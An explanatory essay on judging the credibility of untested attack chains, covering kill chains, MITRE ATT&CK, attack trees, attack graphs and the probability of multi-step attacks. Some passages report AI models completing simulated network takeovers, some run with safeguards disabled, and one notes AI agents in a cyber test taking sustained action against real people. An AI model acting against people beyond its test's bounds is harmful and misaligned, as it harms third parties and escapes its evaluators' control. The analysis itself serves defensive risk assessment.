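# Judging the credibility of attack chains no one has demonstrated end to end

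## What is an attack chain, and when has one been demonstrated?

An attack chain is a sequence of steps, each relying on the result of earlier ones, that ends in the attacker's goal. The idea is most common in computer security, where an intruder can rarely get from the open internet to a company's most valuable data in a single step. Analysts of nuclear and biological terrorism, and more recently of artificial intelligence, reason about similar sequences. Often nobody has carried out the whole sequence, but different groups have demonstrated some of the steps, such as the first and the third. In a composition argument, a writer combines these results and concludes that the whole attack is possible, or even likely. Some composition arguments have proved right and others badly wrong, and it is hard to tell which in advance.

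A burglary can illustrate the technical cases. A thief plans to steal the cash in a jeweller's safe by opening the back door with a copied key, crossing the shop while the guard is absent, and emptying the safe, which somebody has left open. The back-door key is of a type that any locksmith will copy without asking questions. This is a vulnerability, which NIST, the US standards agency, defines in its glossary entry *vulnerability* as a weakness that a threat source could exploit or trigger. An exploit is the method, or in computing often the code, that takes advantage of the weakness, which in this case is the duplicate key.

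Suppose the jeweller's nephew, worried about the lock, has a key copied, turns it once in the back door and goes home. He has produced a proof of concept, a working example which shows that a weakness is real but not that an attack using it is reliable. GitHub's *One day short of a full chain* describes such examples as demonstrating risk "without any real expectation of reliably compromising a targeted system", and adds that much research stops there. The nephew's test also doesn't show whether a thief could get past the guard or open the safe. Analysts consider all three barriers together using kill chains, which divide an attack into ordered phases, and attack trees, which branch from the goal down to the steps that would achieve it.

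### Possible, reliable, likely

Suppose the nephew's key turned in the lock, a passer-by once photographed the guard's empty chair, and a former clerk remembers the safe standing open overnight. If all of this is true of the same shop, and can be true on the same night, then the burglary is possible. That doesn't mean anyone could do it reliably. The guard may leave the chair one night in thirty, the clerk may forget to close the safe about as often, and a thief in the street can't tell when both will happen together. It also doesn't mean anyone will do it. The safe may hold only forty pounds, the nephew and the locksmith may be the only people who know about the key, or the shop next door may have no guard at all. Further testing of the lock wouldn't settle either question.

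Security writers often go straight from the first claim to the last. Cormac Herley, a researcher at Microsoft, collected examples. His *Unfalsifiability of security claims* (2016) quotes a popular textbook's claim that attackers "can (and will) use any means they can". The argument for this step is that many attacks over a network take so few resources to attempt that, if one is possible, somebody will presumably try it eventually.

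The strength of that argument depends on the attack. When Apple announced larger rewards for reports of flaws in its products in October 2025, it wrote that the only system-level attacks it observes against iPhones come from mercenary spyware. These chains cost millions of dollars to develop and are used against very few people, while Apple has more than 2.35 billion active devices. The attacks are real, but nearly every phone owner is very unlikely to face one. Apple also offers up to $1 million for an attack that works purely by wireless from nearby and requires no action by the victim, though it says it has never observed one in the real world. But the cost of a chain varies and can fall over time. GitHub's researchers report that one person assembled their chain against certain Android phones from published research, with no special resources beyond time.

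An attack that usually fails can still be likely if the attacker can retry without serious consequences. In April 2026, the British government's AI Security Institute tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview on a simulated 32-step takeover of a company network. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that the model completed the whole sequence in 3 of 10 attempts. This shows that the full attack is possible in that setting. Whether that success rate is good enough for an attacker depends on the consequences of a failed attempt. The simulation had none, since the model was not penalized for actions that would have set off security alerts.

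### Degrees of demonstration

Between a bare assertion and an actual crime lies a range of evidence, which runs roughly as follows.

1. Asserted. Someone argues that a thief could rob the jeweller, and has shown no step.
2. Steps shown separately, in different settings. A locksmith copies a key in one town, a guard goes missing in another, and a shop in a third leaves its safe open.
3. Some neighbouring steps joined. A tester enters the jeweller's with the copied key, walks past the empty chair and stops in front of the safe.
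4. The whole run in a laboratory. Testers build a replica of the shop and go from the street to the cash.
5. The whole run against a defended, realistic target. The owner hires testers to rob the real shop on an ordinary night and does not tell the guard.
6. Carried out in the world. A thief empties the safe.

Composition arguments usually use steps shown separately to support a claim about the real shop. An end-to-end demonstration is one continuous run from the attacker's starting position to the goal, with no step assumed or supplied by the tester, so the laboratory run is the first item on the list that can qualify. The list ranks evidence that a chain works, not danger, since a crime that succeeded once against a lock nobody sells any more may matter less than two joined steps against a lock on every door. Official scales such as CERT/CC's *Exploit Maturity*, which runs from unreported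 through proof of concept to attacked, grade only one weakness at a time.

Published tests seldom match one point on the list exactly, so it helps to ask what the testers supplied. GitHub's researchers combined three separate flaws so that a visit to a malicious website could end in full control of an affected Android phone. But some crucial parts of the chain had only reached Chrome Beta, the browser's trial version, when the researchers reported them. The work therefore comes close to a whole run in a laboratory but falls short of a run against the phones most people were carrying.

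Whether an attack has been demonstrated end to end also depends on where it begins. In its 32-step test, the AI Security Institute gave the model access to the network, and concluded that the model could attack small, weakly defended systems once someone had gained such access. This is an end-to-end demonstration for an attacker who is already inside, but it omits the first step for an outsider, which is gaining access.

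By December, the AI Security Institute had reported in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) that two OpenAI models took over a better-secured simulated network, with no deliberately planted route in, on every completed run. The models ran with their cyber safeguards disabled, so a member of the public would also have to get past those. The news site Thesis9 adds in *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) that no security team was watching and that a setup error gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start. This is much stronger evidence than the April result, but it still comes from a laboratory.

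Some tests are run against defended, realistic targets, and banking has the most formal version. Under the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/1190* (2025), large financial institutions in the EU must have testers attack their live systems without telling the defending staff. The Commission contrasts this with ordinary penetration tests, which often examine a single system in isolation and do not assess a full attack on an institution's people, processes and technology.

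Even here, testers who cannot advance on their own may get a "leg-up" from the few insiders who manage the test, such as information or access to an internal network, so that they can go on to the next steps. A test with a leg-up in the middle amounts to two shorter demonstrations with a gap between them, but a summary that omits the leg-up will make it look like one long demonstration. The ending is also artificial, because testers aim for agreed objectives, called "flags" in the regulation, and may not intentionally interrupt a bank's critical functions. If the imagined attacker's goal is to stop a bank from working, the final step remains an inference.

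### Why proven steps may not join

One step may not produce what the next step needs. The jeweller's back-door key is useless to the thief if the safe stands in an inner room with its own lock. In GitHub's chain, the first flaw gave an attacker control of one part of the Chrome browser, but that part runs inside a sandbox, a sealed-off compartment designed to contain such intrusions. The flaw that gave control of the whole phone required the privileges of an ordinary app, which the sandbox withholds. These two flaws were therefore not enough, and the chain needed a third to escape the sandbox. Apple's reward scheme still pays researchers who submit "multiple components that cannot be linked together", but proportionally less than those who submit a working chain.

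Settings may also differ. GitHub's researchers needed a phone with a particular maker's chips and a browser with particular flaws, before any of the flaws had been fixed. An analyst who combines demonstrations from a dozen papers can easily end up describing a device that no one has ever owned. The people may differ too, and an attacker may be unable to reproduce a step that took a specialist laboratory a year, even with the published paper.

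A successful step can also alert the defender and make later steps fail. Suppose the locksmith mentions the odd request to the jeweller, who changes the lock and tells the guard to stay put. The first step has succeeded, but the other two will no longer work. Testing each step separately misses this problem because every test begins with a defender who suspects nothing. The AI Security Institute could not say for sure whether Mythos Preview would be able to attack well-defended systems, partly because its tests had no active defenders and no penalty for raising alarms. The European Commission requires secrecy in bank tests for a related reason, since staff who knew about a test would be more alert than usual, which would change the result. Its rules also allow, as a last resort, a method named "catch-and-release", in which the testers carry on after the defenders detect them. This is a sensible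 way to learn about the later steps, but it does not demonstrate the whole attack, because the defenders had already caught the testers.

A missing link can still be filled in later. GitHub's researcher closed the gap between browser and phone with the sandbox flaw, and the two OpenAI models found routes through Zero Energy that its builders had not put there. A gap between two proven steps should lower confidence in the chain, and should lower it further the harder capable people have tried to close the gap without success.

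### Why many chains stay untested

Often an attack chain has not been demonstrated end to end because nobody has been legally free to try it. Entering a computer system without the owner's permission is a crime in most countries, so lawfully testing a whole chain that runs through a supplier, a bank and a telephone company requires consent from all three. Even the EU's bank testers, who have about as much legal freedom as anyone outside a government, may not touch systems outside the agreed scope without authorisation.

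Testing can also do harm. The Commission lists system crashes and lost or disclosed data among the risks of attacking live systems. Simulations are safer but not risk-free. In *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), the AI Security Institute reports that AI agents in one of its cyber tests took sustained action against real people. The institute then paused its highest-risk cyber tests while it tightened security. The problem is worse for biological and nuclear weapons, because a complete demonstration would itself be a catastrophe.

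Many of the remaining chains are never demonstrated because a full test is too expensive. A European bank test requires at least 12 weeks of active attack plus about four weeks of intelligence gathering, and an outside attacking team must include a manager with five years' experience and at least two other testers. The Commission therefore limits these tests to institutions for which the burden is justified.

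Finally, people who have a complete demonstration may keep quiet about it because it would be useful to attackers. Apple, for example, denies rewards to researchers who publish a flaw before a fix is available. A chain with no public demonstration may therefore have been demonstrated privately to the manufacturer and be awaiting a fix.

The lack of a demonstration is therefore stronger evidence that an attack won't work in some cases than in others. Gatekeeper, the Mac's main barrier against malicious software, has been part of Apple's reward scheme since 2020, and Apple says it has never received a report of a complete bypass that needs no action by the user. This is some evidence that no such bypass exists, because researchers had permission to look and a reason to report what they found. The evidence is weaker because Apple felt the need to offer $100,000 to encourage deeper research,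 and because anyone who found a bypass could have sold it elsewhere. If nobody can lawfully or safely attempt an attack, the lack of a demonstration is almost no evidence that it would fail.

### False alarm and false reassurance

Someone who judges a composition argument can make two opposite mistakes. They can raise a false alarm by treating a chain as a serious threat when its steps do not join, or when nobody able to complete it will do so. They can also give false reassurance by dismissing a chain because no one has demonstrated it end to end, only for someone to complete it later. In AI policy, the choice between these two risks is called the "evidence dilemma". According to the law firm Wiggin's summary, policymakers can act quickly on limited evidence and perhaps inhibit innovation, or wait for sufficient evidence and intervene too late.

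False alarms are harder to expose than false reassurance. Herley's main argument is that observation can show a system to be insecure but never secure, because an attack that has not happened may simply not have happened yet. Herley used a six-character lowercase password at a major online retailer for fifteen years without incident, yet anyone who had warned that a criminal would guess it could still say the attack was coming. A false alarm with no deadline can therefore last indefinitely, and the precautions it inspired pile up, because a year without an attack does not disprove it. To avoid this, the person giving the warning can state in advance when and under what conditions the attack should occur, so that events can prove the warning wrong. False reassurance needs no such remedy because the first successful attack exposes it, though only by harming the victims.

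## How do kill chains and attack trees join steps into an attack?

Analysts who think several weaknesses could be combined into an attack usually describe them with a standard model. A kill chain lists the steps in order, an attack tree sorts them into requirements and alternatives, and an attack graph records what each step requires and what the attacker gains from it. Defenders use these models to choose what to fix. People also use them to judge attacks that nobody has tried, and for that purpose how each model joins one step to the next matters a good deal.

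### The kill chain

The term "kill chain" comes from the US military, whose doctrine divides a strike into finding, fixing, tracking, targeting and engaging an enemy, and assessing the result. Hutchins, Cloppert and Amin (2011), of the arms manufacturer Lockheed Martin, adapted it to computer network intrusions in *Intelligence-Driven Computer Network Defense*. Their intrusion kill chain has seven phases.

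1. Reconnaissance. The intruder selects and studies a target.
2. Weaponization. The intruder packs malicious code into something deliverable, such as a document.
3. Delivery. The package reaches the target, often by email.
4. Exploitation. A software flaw, or a deceived user, sets the code running.
5. Installation. The code leaves a backdoor, so that the intruder can stay.
6. Command and control. The infected computer contacts the intruder, who can now direct it.
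7. Actions on objectives. The intruder does what they came to do, which is usually to steal data.

The phases grew out of real intrusions. A member of the Lockheed Martin team, writing for SANS, a security training organisation, credited the team's methods to six years of work in network defence. In the best-documented case, on 3 March 2009, five people received an email about an aerospace conference with an infected PDF attached. A similar email about a missile defence conference followed a day later. A third, on 23 March, had a new sender, new recipients and the subject line "Celebrities Without Makeup", and it exploited a flaw in PowerPoint that neither Microsoft nor the defenders had known about. But the intruders had reused the backdoor from the first two emails and an internet address from the second, so the defenders could still block the attack on delivery.

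From such cases, Hutchins and colleagues argue that an intruder must complete every phase while a defender needs to stop only one, and that intruders therefore have "no inherent advantage over defenders". This is compatible with the old security proverb that an attacker has to find only one way in. One block is enough to stop a single chain because every phase is necessary, but the intruder may have many chains to choose from, and a block stops only those that pass through it. A jeweller who fits a better lock to the back door stops a thief with a copied key but not one who comes through the skylight. The Lockheed Martin team stopped the third chain on 23 March because it reused parts from the earlier ones. If the intruders had replaced everything, the record of the first two emails would have been little help.

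For an untried attack, the kill chain works best as a list of questions. If someone describes a new way to break into a bank's network but doesn't explain command and control, the gap is obvious. Filling in all seven phases doesn't show that the attack would work, because an analyst can do so without checking that each phase produces what the next one needs. The analyst also has to assume that these seven phases are the right ones.

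None of the 2009 intruders reached the seventh phase, and the Lockheed Martin team examined the attachments to work out what the code would have done. Hutchins and colleagues recommend doing this after every blocked attack and call it synthesis. This composition argument is unusually strong because all the parts arrived in one package from one attacker, who presumably meant them to work together. An analyst who combines exploitation from one conference talk with installation from another can't assume that the two were meant to work together.

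### ATT&CK, a catalogue of techniques

MITRE, a non-profit research organisation that works for the US government, publishes a much more detailed catalogue called ATT&CK. *MITRE ATT&CK* (Strom, Applebaum and colleagues, 2018) defines a tactic as an attacker's short-term goal, such as keeping access to a network. A technique is a means to that goal, and a procedure is the specific way a real attacker carried out the technique. The first public version, in May 2015, had 96 techniques under 9 tactics. By October 2026, the part that covers company networks had grown to 227 techniques and 479 sub-techniques under 15 tactics, according to MITRE's *Updates* (2026).

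MITRE shows the tactics as columns in a table, but its *Frequently Asked Questions* explain that the tactics are unordered and may not all occur in one intrusion. Picking one technique from each column therefore does not show that they form an attack. Every technique picked could come from a real incident even if no one has ever used any two of them together.

The catalogue contains some evidence about which techniques are compatible. Entries for techniques that raise an intruder's privileges must record the permissions needed beforehand and the permissions gained. It also profiles known attacker groups, with references for each technique a group has used. Two techniques used by the same group are more likely to be compatible, although the group may have used them years apart on different victims.

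Not every technique in ATT&CK has been seen in an attack. Most come from publicly reported incidents, but Strom and colleagues also allow techniques from published research with no known criminal use, if attackers seem likely to adopt them. According to MITRE's *Updates* (2025), ATLAS, its sister catalogue for attacks on AI systems, now grades each technique as feasible, demonstrated or realized, where "feasible" means that it has worked in a research or academic setting. The grades apply to individual techniques, so even a chain made entirely of realized techniques may never have been run.

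Strom and colleagues tell analysts reading incident reports not to assume that an attacker used a technique unless the report states it or the incident could not have happened any other way. Few composition arguments would meet this standard, because most rely on steps that are merely plausible.

### Attack trees

The cryptographer Bruce Schneier popularised a model that handles alternatives as well as requirements. Schneier (1999), in *Attack Trees*, takes opening a safe as the goal and works downwards from it. The main branches are these:

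- Open the safe (OR)
  - Pick the lock
  - Cut the safe open
  - Install the safe badly, so that it is easy to open later
  - Learn the combination (OR)
    - Find it written down
    - Get it from the owner (OR)
      - Bribe the owner
      - Threaten the owner
      - Eavesdrop (AND)
        - Listen to the owner's conversation
        - Get the owner to say the combination

Schneier first marks each leaf, an item with nothing below it, as possible or impossible. An OR node requires only one of its children, the items directly below it, so it is possible if any of them is. An AND node requires all of its children, so it is possible only if they all are. Schneier's sample tree has two possible attacks, cutting the safe open and bribing the owner.

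Like other composition arguments, the AND rule can fail when the steps are possible only in different circumstances. If the jeweller will say the combination aloud only at home, a bug in the office won't pick it up, even though an analyst could honestly have marked both leaves as possible.

Schneier then replaces the marks with costs. An OR node takes the cost of its cheapest child, because an attacker needs only one of them, and an AND node takes the sum of its children's costs. Suppose it would cost a thief £25,000 to pick the lock on the jeweller's safe, £9,000 to cut it open, or £15,000 to bribe someone who knows the combination. Bugging the office would cost £2,000 and tricking the jeweller into talking would cost £10,000. These prices are invented, and the other branches cost more. Eavesdropping requires both the bug and the trick, so it costs £12,000. That is less than the bribe, so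 learning the combination also costs £12,000. The root takes the lowest of £25,000, £9,000 and £12,000, so the cheapest attack is to cut the safe open for £9,000.

The analyst finds the cheapest attack by working back down from the root, following the cheapest child at each OR node and every child at each AND node. Here the cheapest attack is cutting the safe. If the jeweller buys a thicker safe that would cost an attacker £30,000 to cut, the figure at the root rises only to £12,000, because the cheapest attack is then the bug and the trick together.

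Schneier gives a similar example about opening a safe. The cheapest attack that requires no special equipment is a $20,000 bribe. A pay rise for the person who knows the combination might increase the bribe to $80,000, but the thief could then open the safe for $60,000, presumably by hiring thugs to make threats instead.

These figures also show how much the result depends on the values assigned to the leaves. When Schneier marked the leaves as possible or impossible, cutting and bribery were the only attacks that worked, so threats must have counted as impossible. A few paragraphs later, he gives threats a cost of $60,000. Schneier warns that the values are only illustrations and that real ones would take "painstaking research". For an attack that nobody has tried, there may be little to research, and the figure at the root looks just as exact even if the leaf values are guesses.

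### When the arithmetic works

Mauw and Oostdijk, in *Foundations of Attack Trees*, worked out when an analyst can trust this kind of calculation. They define an attack as a collection of basic actions, all of which the attacker must perform, and a tree as a compact way to write down a set of alternative attacks. The set for entering a building might be {steal key, open door}, {force lock, open door} and {pick lock, open door}.

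An attribute is a function that assigns a value, such as a cost, to each basic action. It comes with one operation for combining actions that the attacker needs together and another for combining alternatives. For the cheapest attack these are addition and the minimum. Suppose that stealing the key costs 3, forcing the lock 5, picking it 8 and opening the door 1. The cheapest attack on the list costs

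min(3 + 1, 5 + 1, 8 + 1) = 4.

Working up the tree from the leaves gives 1 + min(3, 5, 8), which is also 4. The answers agree because addition distributes over the minimum: x + min(y, z) = min(x + y, x + z). Mauw and Oostdijk require this property and require that the order and grouping of the values make no difference. The result then doesn't depend on how the analyst drew the tree.

Some reasonable-looking attributes fail the test, and Mauw and Oostdijk's example is the cost of defence. To stop one attack, a defender blocks its cheapest action, and to stop several, the defender adds up the costs of stopping each one. Suppose securing the door costs 5, and preventing key theft, forcing or picking costs 4 each. Working up the tree, the defender compares blocking all three methods for 12 with securing the door for 5, and chooses the door. Working through the list of attacks, each one costs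 4 to stop, for a total of 12. The correct answer here is 5, because securing the door blocks a step that all three attacks share and, as in the kill chain, blocking one step is enough to stop an attack.

Mauw and Oostdijk treat an attack as a collection of actions and leave out their order. The goal in one of their trees is a free lunch, and one way to get it is to order a meal and escape through the bathroom window. Climbing out of the window first and ordering afterwards would count as the same attack. An analyst can therefore do every calculation on a tree correctly even if its steps could never follow one another.

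### Attack graphs

Each step in an attack graph has preconditions, which must hold before the attacker can take the step, and results, which hold afterwards. Mauw and Oostdijk treat attack graphs as a separate line of research concerned with sequences of events, and cite 1998 work by Cynthia Phillips and Laura Painton Swiler.

A kill chain or an attack tree can list the browser flaw and the phone flaw in GitHub's Android chain without showing the gap between them. An attack graph shows the gap because the browser flaw's result doesn't match the phone flaw's precondition, so no path joins them until someone adds the sandbox escape.

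A program can search for a path by starting with what the attacker already has. It adds the results of every step whose preconditions the attacker meets, and repeats this until nothing new appears. If the goal is among the results, a path exists.

Such programs usually assume that an attacker never loses a gain already made. This assumption, called monotonicity, greatly reduces the computation. With 20 possible gains, each of which the attacker may or may not hold, there are 2^20 possible situations, or just over a million. If gains are permanent, the program only has to add to a list that can't grow beyond 20.

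Real attackers can lose what they have gained, as when an exploit crashes the computer it was meant to control or an administrator changes a stolen password. Suppose the jeweller's guard always switches on an alarm before leaving the chair. A thief can get past the empty chair or cross the shop while the alarm is off, but can't do both on the same visit. A program that treats "guard absent" and "alarm off" as permanent gains will find a path to the safe that doesn't exist.

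This assumption can only make the attacker look stronger. If a graph still contains no path to the goal, then no attack exists, provided that the list of steps and conditions is complete and correct. A path shows only that the attack deserves a proper test. The absence of a path is therefore more informative for judging untried attacks, but the list it depends on cannot include flaws that nobody has discovered yet.

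### What the models leave out

*Adversary Models*, a course page from Portland State University, criticises the kill chain for being linear, since real intruders go back to earlier steps or do several things at once. The kill chain also doesn't cover insiders or attacks through a supplier. For example, a clerk who copies the customer list on their last day doesn't need delivery or command and control. Hutchins and colleagues might not object, because they presented the kill chain as a model of computer espionage.

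ATT&CK had a similar gap. MITRE built it around intruders who steal information, and did not add a tactic for damaging or disrupting systems until 2019, after a rise in ransomware and disk-wiping attacks. The 2018 version therefore had no tactic that covered the final step of an act of sabotage. A poor fit with a model is weak evidence against an attack's credibility, particularly if the attacker's purpose is new.

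A different problem with trees is that they contain only what somebody thought of. Shostack's *Threat Modeling* (2014) gives the example of a burglar who pours liquid nitrogen on a safe and hits it with a hammer. If the designer's tree lacks that branch, the safe probably won't resist the attack, and the designer can't know when the tree is finished. Schneier's *Secrets and Lies* (2000) describes a real attack on a home where the owner's door and window alarms made no difference to the attacker. Schneier's remedy is to pass the tree to other people, over several months if necessary, and let them add to it.

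If an analyst forgets an alternative under an OR node, the system looks safer than it is, and if the analyst forgets a requirement under an AND node, the attack looks easier than it is. The usual checks are mainly for forgotten alternatives. Shostack tells analysts to ask of each node whether there is another way it could happen, and recommends building trees from OR nodes. Analysts should also mark attacks that some defence already prevents, but neither Shostack nor Schneier suggests searching for forgotten requirements. This is a sensible priority for someone protecting a safe, but for someone judging a composition argument, the search for forgotten requirements is the most important check.

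Even the notation can leave it unclear whether steps are requirements or alternatives. Shostack prints an outline of an attack on voting equipment in which "gather knowledge" and "gain insider access" could be read either way. They are meant as requirements, to be met in that order, so a reader who takes them for alternatives will think the attack much easier than it is.

The third common criticism is that attackers don't simply choose the cheapest route. Buldas, Laud and colleagues, in *Rational Choice of Security Measures via Multi-Parameter Attack Trees*, assume that attackers also weigh what they would gain, how likely they are to succeed and what they would pay if caught. The expected profit is

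−cost + p × (gain − penalty after success) − (1 − p) × penalty after failure,

where p is the chance of success and each penalty is an average that allows for the chance of getting away with it. In one of their examples, an attack that costs $14,000 could bring in $150,000. With one chance in ten of success and average penalties of $2,000 and $1,000, the attacker should expect to lose $100, and Buldas and colleagues class the attack as unlikely.

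Their main example is a simplified version of a real analysis, with the figures changed. A software company fears that a competitor will steal its code and reach the market first, which would be worth $6 million to the competitor. The authors compare three ways to steal the code.

| Method | Cost | Chance of success | Expected profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bribe a programmer | $1,000,000 | 9% | −$561,000 |
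| Attack the network | $11,000 | 0.27% | $4,289 |
| Hire a robber | $101,000 | 45% | $2,489,000 |

Schneier's cost rule selects the network attack because it is by far the cheapest. But that attack almost never works, so a competitor seeking profit would hire the robber instead. After paying for the robbery and for turning the code into a product, and allowing for a possible lawsuit, the competitor would have an expected profit of $319,000.

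The extra realism has drawbacks. Buldas and colleagues multiply the chances of the separate steps, which is correct only if the steps are independent, and they concede that this may not hold. They also acknowledge that picking the best child at each OR node may no longer find the attacker's best overall plan. To be certain, an analyst would have to try every combination, and a tree with ten two-way choices has 1,024 of them. They say the method is a poor fit for terrorism.

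### Plans or forecasts?

Defenders of the models reply to these criticisms that the models exist to plan defences and were never forecasts. Ranum (2014), in *Breaking Cyber Kill Chains*, describes the kill chain as a way to frame incident response and analysis, useful for reasoning about "why and how we do things in security". MITRE (2012) used it this way, matching phases with defensive actions, such as searching open sources for early warnings during reconnaissance. For that purpose it hardly matters whether a particular sequence will ever occur, because a defence against delivery is useful against any chain that includes delivery.

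For the kill chain and ATT&CK, the reply is mostly fair. Hutchins and colleagues do discuss predicting future intrusions, but only from the repeated habits of an intruder they have already observed. Strom and colleagues warn against treating ATT&CK as a checklist of things to address.

The reply is much weaker for attack trees. Schneier's patent, *Method and apparatus for analyzing information systems using stored tree database structures* (1998), describes a method for quantifying the overall security of a system. The 1999 article suggests that analysts could give each node a probability of success or a likelihood that an attacker will try it. Buldas and colleagues sort attacks into likely and unlikely. These are forecasts, and companies base spending on them. In the software example, one security firm charges $2 million to halve the robber's chance of breaking in, and another charges $1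 million to double the average penalties for the robber's break-in. Buldas and colleagues recommend the $2 million package because it is the only one of the two that makes the competitor's plan unprofitable.

Ranking attacks requires much less accuracy than forecasting them, as the same example shows. The authors put the robber's chance of breaking in at 50%. By their formula, robbery remains the most profitable way to steal the code as long as that chance is above about 4%, but the competitor's overall plan becomes unprofitable, and so unlikely, below about 43%. An expert could overestimate the robber's chance tenfold and still be right to tell the company to guard against robbery first, but a much smaller error would make the expert wrong about whether to expect the attack at all.

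## How likely is the whole attack if each step is likely?

The steps of a real attack often aren't independent, though Buldas and colleagues multiply their chances as if they were. An intruder good enough to pass the first barrier can probably pass the second, and a defender who has noticed the first step will be watching for the next.

### The chain rule

For an attack with three steps, A, B and C, the exact rule is

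P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B given A) × P(C given A and B).

The chance that a three-step attack succeeds is P(A) × P(B given A) × P(C given A and B). P(B given A) is a conditional probability, the chance that step B succeeds given that step A has succeeded. It is defined as P(A and B) divided by P(A), and P(C given A and B) is defined in the same way, so the product cancels to P(A and B and C). The rule therefore holds however the steps are related. If success at some steps doesn't change the chance of success at the others, the steps are independent and the rule reduces to P(A) × P(B) × P(C).

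Suppose a copied key to a jeweller's back door always works, the guard leaves his post one night in thirty, and the clerk forgets to close the safe one night in thirty. If the two lapses are independent, they coincide one night in 900, or about once in two and a half years. If both happen on the same nights because the guard and the clerk go to the pub together, they coincide one night in thirty. If each person takes extra care whenever the other lapses, the lapses never coincide. Watching the guard and the clerk separately would give a rate of one night in thirty for each in all three cases, so it couldn't show which case applies.

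### Five steps at 80%

If an attack has five independent steps and each succeeds 80% of the time, the whole attack succeeds 33% of the time (0.8^5). Overestimating every step, or underestimating every step, changes the result considerably. If the true rate per step is 90%, the whole attack succeeds 59% of the time, and if it is 70%, the attack succeeds 17% of the time.

If five steps each succeed on 80% of attempts and we can't assume the steps are independent, the whole attack could succeed on anywhere from 0% to 80% of attempts. The rate is 80% if every step fails on the same fifth of attempts, and 0% if each step fails on a different fifth, because every attempt then fails at some step. Both extremes are unrealistic, but testing the steps separately can't rule out either.

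A more realistic case is a mixture of attackers. Suppose half of them are experts who succeed at every step, and the other half are novices who succeed at each step 60% of the time. The average for each step is still 80%, but the chance for the whole attack is

0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.6^5 = 0.54.

The figure is higher because the early steps remove novices. Of 100 attackers, 50 experts and 30 novices get past the first step, so the success rate rises to 85% at the second step and 95% by the fifth. An analyst who entered 80% at every step would be using the average for all attackers, which is too low for those who remain after the first step.

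The 54% is an average that applies to neither kind of attacker. The attack is certain to work for an expert and has an 8% chance of working for a novice, so someone deciding whether to worry would learn more by finding out which kind is interested. The same arithmetic applies if the targets differ instead, since a company that has neglected one defence has quite possibly neglected others.

### Retries and alarms

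Most attackers can try again after a failure. If they get three independent tries at each step, and each try still has an 80% chance of success, the chance of passing a step rises to 1 − 0.2^3, or 99.2%, and the chance of completing all five steps rises from 33% to 96%.

Repeated attempts may not be independent either. A second try helps if the first failed through bad luck, such as a guard who happened to look up. If the key is for a different make of lock, it will fail every time, and the thief may do better to try another shop. Against ten separate targets, each with an independent 33% chance of success, an attacker who doesn't care which one falls has a 98% chance of at least one success. Automation means this approach takes less effort. *Defending Against Malicious Use of Agentic Offensive Frameworks* (2026), from the US cybersecurity agency CISA, reports that intruders with AI-driven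 tools use familiar techniques but pursue more organisations through a wider variety of paths.

Alarms work against retries. Suppose each failure has a 50% chance of ending the operation, because the defender notices and throws the attacker out. The attacker then fails a try and survives it with a probability of 0.2 × 0.5, or 0.1. With three tries, the chance of passing a step is

0.8 + 0.1 × 0.8 + 0.1^2 × 0.8 = 0.888,

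and the chance of passing all five is 0.888^5, or 55%. A defender who misses half of the failures has still removed most of the advantage that retries gave. Even unlimited tries would leave the figure at 55%, because an attacker who keeps failing soon gets caught.

A successful step can give the attacker away too. In the version with one try per step, suppose the defender has a 20% chance of noticing and ending the attack after each of the first four successes. The chance of reaching the goal falls from 33% to 13%, even though each step would still succeed 80% of the time when tested separately.

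### The same attack on two organisations

In advisory AA26-237A, published on 25 August 2026, CISA compared how two organisations responded to the same attack approach. Its red team, which attacks organisations with their permission, targeted a government services body and a water and wastewater utility at the same time. According to IntelFusions' *One SOC caught CISA's red team in 2 minutes. One never did* (2026), the utility's staff caught the first malicious code and took the affected machines off the network in 10, 2 and 20 minutes. At the government body, thousands of false alarms had buried the real ones, and nobody responded. The red team read the security team's email there to find out whether anyone had noticed the attack.

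Reports of the result seem to disagree. *Water sector passes, government sector fails* (Starks, 2026) describes a utility that quickly isolated the attack and stopped it from going further. *CISA Red Team Fully Compromised Two Critical Infrastructure Orgs* (Paganini, 2026) quotes CISA's summary, in which the testers took full control of the network and reached sensitive business systems at both organizations.

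The two accounts are consistent because the tests ran differently. The government body faced one continuous run, while the utility's staff isolated the first intrusion. The testers then switched to what Executive Gov, a trade news site, calls an "assumed-breach approach", in which testers begin with access that they have not had to win. The utility's staff intercepted part of the later activity too, but the testers still got through. In terms of the chain rule, the later steps were likely to succeed at both organisations once the testers had access, and the results differed at the step before, where the utility's staff stopped the first run.

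Two organisations are too few to measure how much a good response helps, and these two presumably differed in more than their security staff. WaterISAC's *CISA’s Red Team Advisory Puts a Water Utility Under the Microscope*, from the American water industry's security network, credits staff who knew what normal activity looked like and had the authority to act fast. It also reports that the testers reached every employee's cloud email. The quick response on the utility's own network did not protect those accounts, so an analyst can't apply one detection rate to every step of a chain.

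### Alternative routes

If an attacker has two independent routes to the goal, each with five steps that are 80% likely to work, each route has a 33% chance of success and the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.67^2, or 55%. Real routes often overlap, which lowers that figure. If the two share their first four steps and differ only in the last, the chance is 0.8^4 × (1 − 0.2^2), or 39%, which is little better than one route. A thief can enter the jeweller's by the back door or the skylight, but has to open the same safe either way. If the safe is the bottleneck, the step that most limits the chance of success, a third way into the shop hardly helps.

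### What intuition does with chains

People who estimate a chain's probability without multiplying the probabilities of its steps tend to overestimate it. Bar-Hillel (1973), in *On the subjective probability of compound events*, asked people to choose between bets that Tversky and Kahneman describe in *Judgment under Uncertainty* (1974). One bet paid out if a marble drawn from a bag was red, when half of the marbles were red. Another paid out if seven draws in a row were red, from a bag in which 90% of the marbles were red and each marble was put back after the draw. The chance of seven reds is 0.9^7, or about 48%, yet most people preferred this bet to the one with a 50% chance.

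They made the opposite mistake when only one of several events had to happen, underestimating the chance of winning. A third bet paid out if at least one of seven draws was red, from a bag in which only 10% of the marbles were red. This bet had a 52% chance of winning, but most people preferred the single draw.

Tversky and Kahneman attribute both results to anchoring. People start from a number in front of them, here the 90% or the 10%, and don't adjust it far enough. Tversky and Kahneman found the same habit in high school students who had five seconds to estimate 8 × 7 × 6 × 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1. The median answer was 2,250. A group that saw the numbers in ascending order gave a median of 512. Both medians were far below the correct answer, 40,320.

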